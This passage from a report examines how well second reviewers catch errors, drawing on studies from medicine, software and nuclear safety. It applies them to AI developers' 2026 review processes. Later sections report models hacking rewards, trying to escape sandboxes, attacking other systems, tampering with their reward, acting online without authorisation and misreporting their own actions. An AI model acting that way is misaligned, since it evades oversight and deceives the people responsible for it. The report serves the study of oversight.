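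Even a reviewer who finds an error may not stop it. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, one of five radiation therapists pointed out every fault in a set of scans and understood the danger, but then got distracted and approved all the scans.

### Code and spreadsheets

In the 1970s, Michael Fagan of IBM introduced formal software inspections, in which the members of a small team prepare separately, go through the code together and record the errors for the programmer to fix. In a 1976 paper, Fagan reported that inspections had found 82% of the errors discovered in one business program and testing had found the rest. The figure leaves out errors that nobody discovered, and Fagan did not compare inspections with a single careful reader.

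In a 1997 experiment on a commercial product, Adam Porter, Harvey Siy, Carol Toman and Lawrence Votta randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each inspection, and had either one team or two inspect the code. Neither change significantly affected the rate at which reviewers found defects, though nobody knew how many defects the live code contained. Some combinations made the inspections take much longer. The programmer was not one of the reviewers, so even a single reviewer was a second person checking the code. The experiment is therefore evidence about adding reviewers beyond the first, and it doesn't show that the first is unnecessary.

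In a 1999 experiment, Raymond Panko planted eight errors in a spreadsheet, so he knew how many there were to find. The 60 students who checked it found an average of 63% of the errors working alone and 83% after meeting in groups of three. If three people each had an independent 63% chance of catching an error, together they would catch about 95%. The students were not professional reviewers, and the group meeting gave them more time with the spreadsheet.

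In code review, a colleague reads a change before it becomes part of the program. In a 2022 experiment with 150 developers, Larissa Braz and colleagues found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Also giving them a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further. The radiotherapy checklists may also have worked partly by telling reviewers where to look.

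The evidence on errors that reach users is observational. Shane McIntosh and colleagues reported in 2014 that, in three large open-source projects, parts of the program with little review or little discussion among reviewers tended to have more defects after release. Teams that review carefully may also write and test more carefully, so review may not account for the whole difference.

### A second person or more time

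Two people usually spend more time on a task than one, and most of these studies can't separate the effect of the second person from the effect of the extra time. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) has this problem. Volunteers searched 320 blurred images for a rare target, the letter E, in a task modelled on breast cancer screening. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs whose members could not see each other's results found 71%. But the pairs spent 15.3 seconds on each image, and the individuals spent 8. The study had no group of individuals with twice the time, so one person searching every image twice might have done nearly as well.

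Having a different person do the second check may help. ISMP cites pharmacy research in which people were better at finding others' errors than their own, although rechecking their own work hours or days later also helped. In most of the experiments above, the single checker was looking for errors that the researchers had planted. Planners rereading their own procedures are looking for their own mistakes, which are probably harder to see, so these experiments may understate what an outside reader adds.

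In another experiment, Cymek tested whether the second person should see the first person's results. The second searcher saw marks on the targets that a reliable partner had supposedly found. The marks stopped appearing for the last 80 images, as if the partner had become tired. On those images the pairs found 67% of the targets, close to the 70% that pairs in the first experiment found at the same stage. This seems to contradict the advice to keep checks independent, but the marks were always correct, so the second searcher never had to reject a wrong answer. In a real procedure, a colleague who sees the first answer may have to do so.

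The direct comparisons fall into the three outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Study | One check | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors detected | Nurses, wrong dose, 2018 | 9% | 33% |
| Errors detected | Nurses, wrong vial, 2018 | 54% | 100% |
| Errors detected | Nurses, independent checks, 2026 | 66% | 78% |
| Errors detected | Image search, independent pairs, 2024 | 40% | 71% |
| Errors detected | Students with a spreadsheet, groups of three, 1999 | 63% | 83% |
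| Errors reaching patients | Wards for elderly patients, 1992 | 2.98 per 1,000 doses | 2.12 per 1,000 doses |
| Errors reaching patients | Sydney, check required | 71 per 100 doses | 72 per 100 doses |
| Errors reaching patients | Sydney, check optional | 37 per 100 doses | 29 per 100 doses |
| Harm | US children's intensive care | No significant difference in deaths or length of stay | |

The two hospital studies counted errors too differently for their rates to be compared. The Sydney observers recorded over 200 times as many errors per dose as the 1992 trial, which suggests that the trial either used a much narrower definition of an error or missed most of the errors.

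Pairs can also raise more false alarms. In Cymek's first experiment, pairs raised 3 per 320 images, compared with 1.6 for individuals. That difference would matter little in most settings, but the physicists who flagged nearly every margin would have created a lot of unnecessary work.

### What carries over to AI procedures

There appears to be no published controlled study of people reviewing procedures for AI training or deployment, such as one that gives engineers training plans with known faults and compares one reader with two. Any estimate for AI therefore has to come from other fields.

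The finding that probably transfers best is that a qualified second reader will find some errors the first person left. It has held for nurses, students and volunteers looking for letters, and there is no obvious reason engineers would differ. The size of the gain is much less certain. A nurse makes the same kind of check many times a day, usually with the correct answer on the chart. Someone reviewing a training run may read one long procedure a week and so be less likely to check by habit, but will often have no correct answer to compare it with.

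Neither the 67% from the mock radiotherapy charts nor the 38% from real near misses is a safe estimate of the share of errors a reviewer will find in a training procedure. The kind of error matters more. A learning rate that differs from the approved value is like the wrong radiation dose, and a reviewer with both numbers should usually catch it. A reward calculation that can read the chain of thought is more like the wrong margin. A reviewer looking only at the finished run would have to reconstruct what the software had used, and might not think to try.

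This difference suggests giving reviewers the actual settings as well as the procedure. If the physicists had seen the form on which the user typed the margin, they could have compared two numbers instead of measuring a shape. For an AI run, reviewers could use a printout of the program's settings in the same way, if they knew which settings mattered.

The Sydney hospital's results show that written rules do not guarantee independent checks. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‑Checking*, a 2026 review, lists several reasons that nurses don't follow double-checking policies, including interruptions, heavy workloads, a shortage of second nurses and doubts about whether the check was necessary. Most of these could easily apply at an AI company shortly before a release. A record that two engineers approved a run would not show whether the second had checked anything independently.

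Optional checks were associated with fewer errors in Sydney, which is a reason to let planners decide when to ask for a review. But planners will ask only when they have doubts. Anthropic and Irregular had no doubts about the isolation of their hacking tests, so neither would have requested a review. Reviews could be optional for ordinary settings and compulsory for the few where a planner who is confident but wrong could do serious damage.

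These studies don't show how much harm a review would prevent at an AI developer. Drug errors are common enough to count, but serious accidents in AI training are rare and vary widely. Wasted runs and invalid test results are more common and easier to measure. Reducing them would not prove that the same review prevents the rare, dangerous failures, because the errors that waste the most computing time may not be the ones that open a connection to the internet.

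## Why does a second reviewer miss the same errors as the first?

Whatever hides an error from one reviewer, such as a misleading label, often hides it from the next. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the errors in a training procedure. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the errors, and a third reviewer would bring the figure below 1%. But this multiplication works only if the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error that the first one missed as to catch any other, which is rarely true.

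### Putting a number on dependence

Engineers who assess the risks of nuclear plants have the same problem when one operator checks another. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), the draft of a guide completed in 1983, treats dependence as a scale with five marked points. At zero dependence, the second person is no more or less likely to miss an error because the first person missed it, while at complete dependence the second person misses everything the first one missed. Swain and Guttmann thought both extremes unlikely when one person checks another, and called zero dependence "most unusual".

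Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the handbook's five formulas into one. Let *k* be the second person's miss probability if the two were independent, and let *a* be the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. When the first person has missed an error, the chance that the second person misses it too is:

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

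The second reviewer behaves as if they copied the first reviewer's miss in a fraction *a* of cases and judged the rest independently. The table shows the result for two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors.

| Dependence | *a* | Handbook formula | Second misses what the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *k* | 20% | 4% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 31.4% | 6.3% |
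| High | 1/2 | (1 + *k*)/2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% |

At high dependence, the second reviewer catches 40% of the errors that got past the first, instead of the 80% expected with independence. The proportional increase in errors missed by both is greater for very good reviewers. If each misses only 1% of errors, both would miss 1 in 10,000 if they were independent, but about 1 in 200 at high dependence.

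According to Yang and Park, Swain and Guttmann chose the three middle values of *a* without a documented basis and recommended revising them when data became available, but engineers have used them unchanged for over 40 years. Yang and Park's own early estimates come from students starting up a simulated reactor. In eight example pairs of steps, *a* ranged from about 0.2 to 1, all above the handbook's "moderate" value. However, each example came from at most 16 trials and included at least one student who failed both steps, so very low values were impossible. The same student also did both steps, so the results are weak evidence about two separate reviewers.

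In Westbrook's simulation with nurses, single checks missed 33.7% of the planted errors and independent double checks missed 22.3%. This gives a rough estimate of *a* for two people of about 0.49, almost exactly "high dependence". Some of this dependence may have come from nurses checking less carefully in pairs. Herberger and Boring of Idaho National Laboratory point out that dependence can also be negative, meaning that two people miss the same thing less often than they would if their misses were independent. The pairs in Cymek's image search found 71% of the targets, slightly more than the 64% expected from two unrelated searches at the individuals' rate of 40%.

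Each additional reviewer usually finds fewer new errors. Swain and Guttmann cite an experiment in which experienced inspectors found 45% of the defects in electronic equipment at the first inspection, about 15% more at each of the next two, and essentially none after the sixth. If the second inspection had caught 45% of the remaining defects, it would have found about 25% of the total. For routine work at nuclear plants, Swain and Guttmann advised giving no credit for more than two checkers.

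### Some errors are hard for everyone

Two reviewers can miss the same errors even if they never speak or see each other's work. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) develops the mathematics of shared errors for computer programs that different people write from the same specification. The same mathematics applies to people reviewing the same document.

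Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular error. Two reviewers who work separately both miss that error with probability θ². To get the joint miss rate for the whole document, take the average of θ² over all the errors. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

joint miss rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

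The first term is the result of simple multiplication. The variance measures how much the errors differ in difficulty, and it cannot be negative. Reviewers from the same pool therefore do worse than they would if their misses were independent, unless every error is equally hard to find.

Suppose a reviewer has a 5% chance of missing each error in the easier half and a 55% chance of missing each error in the harder half. The average miss rate is 30%, so if all errors were equally hard to catch, two reviewers working independently would both miss 9% of them. Because difficulty varies, they both miss 15.25%, which is the average of 0.05² and 0.55². The difference of 6.25 percentage points is the variance of the miss rate across errors.

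Out of 1,000 errors, the first reviewer misses 25 easy ones and 275 hard ones. The remaining errors are therefore much harder to find, on average, than the original 1,000, and the second reviewer misses about 1 of the 25 and 151 of the 275. A third reviewer from the same pool would leave 8.3% of the original errors, compared with the 2.7% expected from multiplying the three reviewers' overall miss rates.

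In the mock radiotherapy charts, for example, all eight physicists missed the wrong set of CT images, and a ninth with the same habits probably would have too.

In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to cases where the two programs or reviewers are of different kinds. Each kind has its own θ for every error, and the joint miss rate is the product of the two averages plus their covariance. The covariance is positive if errors that are hard for one kind of reviewer are also hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and the joint miss rate is then lower than it would be if the two reviewers' misses were independent.

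Suppose a procedure has equal numbers of training faults and network faults. A machine-learning engineer misses 5% of the training faults and 55% of the network faults, while a security engineer misses 55% of the training faults and 5% of the network faults. Each misses 30% overall, so multiplying their miss rates predicts that any pair of these reviewers will both miss 9% of the faults.

| Reviewers | Both miss a training fault | Both miss a network fault | Both miss, overall |
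|---|---|---|---|
| Two machine-learning engineers | 0.25% | 30.25% | 15.25% |
| One machine-learning engineer and one security engineer | 2.75% | 2.75% | 2.75% |

The best second reviewer may be someone who catches fewer errors alone than other candidates would. A security specialist who missed 90% of the training faults and 10% of the network faults would miss half of all the errors when working alone. Paired with the machine-learning engineer, this specialist would leave only 5% of the errors undetected, a third of what two machine-learning engineers would leave together.

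These numbers are invented, and real specialists overlap much more. Some faults, like the compiler bug on Claude's servers, are hard for almost everyone to catch. Shared preparation can also make reviewers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing can make each version of a program more reliable but also make the versions less diverse. Giving two reviewers the same checklist could similarly reduce each person's misses but leave both with the checklist's gaps.

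### Twenty-seven versions of one program

This mathematics matters to engineers who use N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer acts on the majority's answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and explains that the cost of writing each program several times limited interest mostly to safety-critical work. With three versions, two correct ones can outvote a faulty one, but the vote fails if two are wrong at the same time.

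In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on one million test cases. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was correct more than 99% of the time. Yet at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight versions failed at once.

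Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level, though they attached many caveats, as Jack Ganssle notes in a blog for embedded-systems engineers. When they asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, which is consistent with some parts being hard for everyone. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later traced the faults behind the failures. They concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked, such as using another programming language, would have done little to prevent the shared faults.

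Supporters of N-version programming objected that the students had written a small program without the strict development methods the technique requires, and that better testing would have removed many of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had misdescribed the work. They had tested one assumption, that versions fail independently, and had not tried to decide whether the whole technique was worthwhile.

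The critics reasonably argued that the effect might be smaller for professional teams, who might share fewer faults. But that does not justify assuming independence, which would still have to be demonstrated for those teams. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption for systems that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

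The extra versions were still useful despite the shared failures. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average set of three versions, voting by majority, would fail about 19 times less often than an average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the set would have failed more than 600 times less often. A company that relied on the larger figure would have seriously underestimated its risk.

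### How people come to share mistakes

Unlike programs, reviewers can influence each other. In 2021, the NRC published a newer method for analyzing how the first person's failure changes the situation in which the next person acts. For reviewers, the most direct change is that the second may see the first's answer before working out their own.

People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. A planner's learning rate deserves far more attention than a random number, so it is harder for a reviewer to set aside.

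Background information can also sway experts. In 2004, an FBI examiner wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed outside expert, who all knew about the earlier identification, confirmed the match. Spanish police then matched the print to someone else. Itiel Dror and colleagues later showed each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to match years before, but said it was the pair from the Mayfield error. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one repeated the original judgement. Five examiners are too few to reliably estimate how often this happens, but the prints had not changed, so what the examiners were told about them probably changed their judgements.

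A reviewer may also search less thoroughly because somebody else is searching. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports an experiment in which participants watched an automated system for failures. Those who shared the job and did not expect feedback on their own performance made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. When participants expected individual feedback, they worked about as well as they did alone, and pairs again did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had earlier studied the same problem with a simulated chemical plant.

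Reviewers may not realise that they are reading less carefully because someone else is also checking. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which inspectors who worked with a robot looked for defects less attentively than those who worked alone, although they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. Asking reviewers whether they feel responsible is therefore a poor test of how carefully they are reading.

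Shared documents can mislead even a diligent, independent reviewer. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a taxpayer who hands an accountant a believable but incorrect record of expenses. The accountant can do all the arithmetic correctly and still get the tax wrong. Similarly, two people who review an evaluation from a prompt stating that the machines have no internet access can both reach the wrong conclusion if that statement is false.

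Reviewers with the same training can also misinterpret an instruction in the same way. In another of Swain and Guttmann's tax examples, someone who adds a column of figures twice in the same direction may misread a badly written 3 as an 8 both times. Adding in the other direction helps somewhat, and waiting a day makes the two additions nearly independent. But waiting does little for an ambiguous instruction, because the person will probably interpret it the same way again. Two engineers who learned at the same company that "offline" means "on stored data" would likewise tend to agree on that meaning, even if the planner meant something else.

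Two reviewers hurrying to meet the same deadline are likely to skip the same long appendix. A second reviewer can also miss errors because their attention is divided. In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, Bell and Swain (1983) give the example of two control-room operators responding to a leak of reactor coolant. One works at the panel while the other gives instructions to a colleague by telephone. Bell and Swain assume, from judgement rather than measurement, that the operator on the telephone will catch only about half of the other's errors, because most of that person's attention is on the call. A reviewer who is also finishing their own training run is in much the same situation.

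Finally, a reviewer may see an error and defer to the person who made it. In a 1966 study by Charles Hofling's team, an unknown doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Twenty-one of them set out to give it before the researchers stopped them. But in a 1977 study where the drug was familiar and nurses could talk to their colleagues, only 2 of 18 went ahead. A junior engineer reviewing a famous researcher's plan will probably also find it easier to object if they know the subject well and can ask someone else first.

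### When another reviewer makes things worse

So far, the extra reviewer has at worst been useless. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argues that added protection can actually reduce safety. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was writing about American nuclear facilities, which had hurried to add guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He described three ways in which this could backfire:

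- *Common-mode error.* An added guard may be the person who helps the attackers. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, a force of 10 has about a 1% chance of including a traitor, and a force of 50 has about a 5% chance.
- *Social shirking.* Guards relax because they expect others to be watching.
- *Overcompensation.* Managers feel safer and take more risks, which can use up the added protection.

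All three have counterparts in AI development. A reviewer with permission to change a sandbox's settings could open it by accident, a second approver might skim because they are relying on the first, and a planner could propose a riskier run because someone else will check it. The risk from extra access is the easiest to avoid, because someone who only reads a procedure and its settings does not need permission to change them.

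The figures from the monitoring experiment allow a rough estimate of the harm from shirking. Suppose one careful reviewer working alone catches 80% of errors, and each of two reviewers sharing the job catches a quarter fewer, or 60%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 16% of errors, slightly fewer than the 20% the careful reviewer misses alone. With moderate dependence they miss 19.4%, which is hardly an improvement, and with high dependence they miss 28%, which is worse than using one careful reviewer.

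Swain and Guttmann did not believe that people would become so careless because their work would be checked that the checker did more harm than good. They knew of no such case in the kind of work they studied. They relied more on experience than on experiments, and the monitoring studies give some reason to doubt them, although those studies found only that pairs did no better than one person and did not find that they did worse.

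In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replies to Sagan with further ways that adding guards could go wrong, and cites some evidence that these were happening at American plants. But he points out that such arguments show only that managers should think carefully about how many guards to use. As Sagan acknowledged, they don't show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode errors could make a larger force less secure, and shirking made the problem worse, but overcompensation alone did not make a larger force less secure. A simulation can show that the argument is consistent, but not how often real organisations reach the point where adding guards reduces security.

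Sagan's argument is strongest where each additional person gains the power to cause a disaster. Reviewing a document is much less dangerous, so for most AI procedures a badly organised second review is more likely to waste time and create false confidence than to cause a disaster.

### Making a review more independent

The easiest change is to withhold the planner's answer from the reviewer. This works well for a single value, such as a learning rate or a data mix, which the reviewer can work out independently and then compare with the planner's. Reviewers can't judge a whole procedure without reading it, but they can write down a few expectations first. For the invented RL run described earlier, a reviewer who knew only the goal might write, "Stop if the reward rises suddenly, because the model may be cheating." They would then open the procedure and find that the planner had told engineers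 to stop only if the reward fell. If they had read the planner's rule first, they might have accepted it as a sensible precaution.

This takes extra time, so it makes sense for the few settings where a confident mistake would be serious. It also helps only when the planner is wrong, as Cymek's experiment with a partner's correct marks suggested.

A reviewer is more likely to catch errors in the planner's source material by using a different source. If the planner relied on a partner's description of the sandbox, the reviewer should check the network log or try the connection directly. Swain and Guttmann assumed that someone who checks routine work against a written procedure misses 10% of errors, while someone who takes their own measurements misses only 1%. They based these figures on factory inspections and their own experience in weapons production, so the difference is more useful than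 the exact values.

Neither change does much to catch errors that are hard for people with a particular background to spot. The two machine-learning engineers in the earlier example already worked without seeing each other's answers, and they still missed 15.25% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a security engineer reduced this to 2.75%. If a developer can add only one more reviewer for an important run, it should usually choose someone who is good at finding what the planner is likely to miss, even if that person knows less about training models.

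A different job title may not be enough to make a reviewer independent. Bell and Swain assumed high dependence between two control-room operators, but only low to moderate dependence between the operators and their shift supervisor. A supervisor may well notice different things, but operators will also find it harder to contradict a supervisor who is wrong. A specialist from another team could bring different knowledge without the supervisor's authority.

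Developers can reduce shirking by recording each reviewer's findings separately and telling reviewers afterwards what they missed, since individual feedback restored the advantage of pairs in the monitoring experiment. Reviewers should submit their findings before discussing the procedure. Discussion can help them settle disagreements, but once one reviewer has heard the other's opinion, no one can tell whether their agreement is independent evidence.

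## How do AI developers review training runs and releases today?

Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their review rules in 2026, after models they were testing broke into other organisations' systems. Most public knowledge of the new rules comes from the companies' own announcements, which explain what staff and partners must do but say much less about how often a review changed a decision. A written policy is weaker evidence than a case where a developer visibly followed its policy to its own disadvantage, and there are only a few such cases.

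### Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards only late in training. Since that model, it has been building tools to catch bad habits that models learn in reinforcement learning (RL). By spring 2026, its review system could no longer keep up with new RL environments.

During the April freeze, Anthropic's teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the underlying software, while environment owners tested and repaired their environments. Anthropic went about a month without its usual changes to do this, which is good evidence that the company will accept some delay for review.

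Anthropic has not said who certifies repaired environments or what that person has to check, so the independence of this new certification is less clear. If the certifier is a teammate of the environment's owner, the two probably share a deadline and many of the same assumptions.

The wrongly dismissed flags are a separate weakness, because more detection would not have fixed them. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects environment owners to help make the flags more accurate. Owners know best whether an odd-looking reward is deliberate, but they also want their environments back in training. A developer could have a second person review a random sample of the dismissed flags. If 5% of the dismissals were wrong, a sample of 60 would include at least one wrong dismissal about 95% of the time.

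Anthropic also tested the effect of faulty environments by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment is a strong reason to review environments, but it doesn't measure how much harm the freeze prevented, because faulty environments would make up a much smaller share of an ordinary run.

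After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review.

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These include the practices outlined in the first section, namely a sealed sandbox, an isolation check before every evaluation, solvable challenges and limits phrased as instructions. Before the test, testers should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining its configuration and then by trying to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. During the test, they should monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic,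 and end the test if the model goes outside its scope.

Anthropic has resumed outside hacking tests with these practices in place and says it follows them internally as well.

The main weakness is that testers check their own work. Anthropic has not said that it will repeat the isolation test itself or ask to see the result. The published practices don't require a second engineer for the test, so an engineer who misunderstood what "isolated" meant could also be the one who confirms the isolation.

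Sealing the network is also not an option for tests that need the internet. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection test would have found nothing wrong. For future tests of unreleased models with internet access, Anthropic plans to work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside its permitted scope. Someone has to make that judgement by reviewing the test plan before the test begins.

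### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 concern an earlier decision, whether to start or continue an RL run at all. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn describes the process as follows:

1. The run's team writes a safety case covering how training will avoid encouraging bad behavior, how the sandbox will contain the model, and how staff will monitor it.
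2. Someone else writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
3. The run's team answers the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

Internal oversight bodies must be able to read the case, and auditors must have enough access to check whether it is true. If a later discovery, such as a new security flaw, undermines the case, staff start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

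Some of OpenAI's technical requirements are specific enough for a reviewer to check on the live system. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) reports that automatic graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning, and that transcripts should go into storage that nobody can later edit. The guidelines cover only RL training, so they don't apply when employees or customers start using the model.

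The dissent is the most unusual part of the process. OpenAI puts it under the heading "Dissents (pre-mortems)", and in a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. A dissenter is told to find fault with a plan, whereas an ordinary reviewer can satisfy everyone by approving it. In the experiment on code review, reviewers were far more likely to find a specific kind of fault when they were told to look for it, and a dissent may have a similar effect.

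However, the dissenter starts work after the team has finished its case, so they are likely to anchor on the team's conclusions unless they write down their own risk estimate before reading the case. Wallstreetcn's wording leaves unclear whether the dissenter comes from the same team or a different one. A teammate would probably share more of the team's blind spots.

Having several veto holders is better than having one only if they notice different things. At OpenAI, the veto holders all work near the top of the company and read the same documents. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz suggests also giving vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. Technical staff would be more useful than the board for finding errors in a procedure, since they are the most likely to have read the settings.

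OpenAI also counts safety in the performance assessments of the leaders responsible for a run. This gives them a reason to take the safety case seriously, but it could also make them reluctant to admit that a case they approved was wrong.

OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it described them as initial and likely to change. By November it said it had introduced safety cases. It does not appear to have published a completed safety case, a dissent, or the number of runs a leader has vetoed. Outsiders therefore know the intended steps but can't tell how well they work.

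Researchers disagree about whether safety cases for AI rest on a sound basis. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for rethinking the foundations of safety cases. It treats a safety case as an argument about deploying a system, whereas OpenAI wants one before training continues, when the finished model doesn't yet exist. At that stage, the team can test the sandbox and present the results as evidence, but it has to predict much of the model's behavior.

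Older industries have learned that a team can write a long safety case without seriously looking for danger. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had already assumed it was safe, and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. A dissent is a sensible precaution against this complacency if the dissenter has enough time and technical access to find something the team missed.

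### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and release

In its safety reviews before staff use and before release, OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards together, because the safeguards serve different purposes at each stage. During training, the company relies mostly on sandboxes with no live internet access. Once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, internal messages, code and other company systems, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports. Safety then depends more on the model's own behavior and on live monitoring. A setting that was safe in training can therefore become dangerous when staff start using the model, even if no one has changed the setting.

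It is harder to tell who checks the decision to move a model forward. OpenAI says that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. This wording doesn't specify whether the advisory group sees every decision or only the difficult ones. The board committee has had formal power over releases since 2024, when Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that it could delay a model until OpenAI met its safety criteria.

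The best public example of a review stopping a release came in September 2026, when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models but was worse at staying within its limits.

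This went better than the GPT-4o update of 2025, when testers had only a vague feeling that something was wrong. In 2026 staff had measured the relevant behavior and could compare it with the previous model's. Even so, the decision was fairly easy. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the new model would not have been good for users. It would be much harder to make such a decision about a model that customers would love and competitors were about to match.

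*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on models it intended to release, while its largest planned RL run remained on hold. Staff also stopped running its most capable models wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. They then reviewed the affected jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under new controls, and others needed further changes. This was close to a review of live configurations, although it took place after an accident and outsiders don't know how many faults staff found.

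At OpenAI, the practice of halting runs has lagged behind policy. In August, the company said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In the September incident, a model in training gained limited internet access through a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The monitoring alerted staff, but the automatic stop failed. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a central control that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research team having built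 a working stop of its own.

### Warnings from OpenAI's own staff

Formal reviews are of little use if managers can ignore what people find. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), reported for The New York Times that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months before the July break-in, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the longer version in the Indian newspaper DT Next, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no new protections followed.

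Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the company takes safety reports seriously and has internal channels for them. He said it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but recognised "a need to move faster". The workers are anonymous, but the reporters saw the messages. OpenAI also acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools, which supports part of the complaint. Better monitoring might not have prevented the break-in, but two people had noticed a real gap early enough for someone to close it.

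Outsiders had similar trouble. In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, reported a bug that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Their report sat in the official system until one of them directly contacted OpenAI's security chief and friends at the company, which then fixed the bug. Findings could easily get lost if they depend on personal connections to reach the right engineer.

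OpenAI's reorganisations may have made it harder for safety staff to object. In July 2026, the company moved its safety teams back under research. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* (2026) reports that they now answer to Mia Glaese, a vice-president who also heads alignment. OpenAI later split up the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) counts this as the third safety group the company has broken up.

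One reasonable argument for the new arrangement is that safety staff who work beside researchers learn about a run sooner and can suggest changes while they are still easy to make. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. But the committee on the Space Shuttle's software wanted reviewers to have separate management because a shared manager can put the schedule first.

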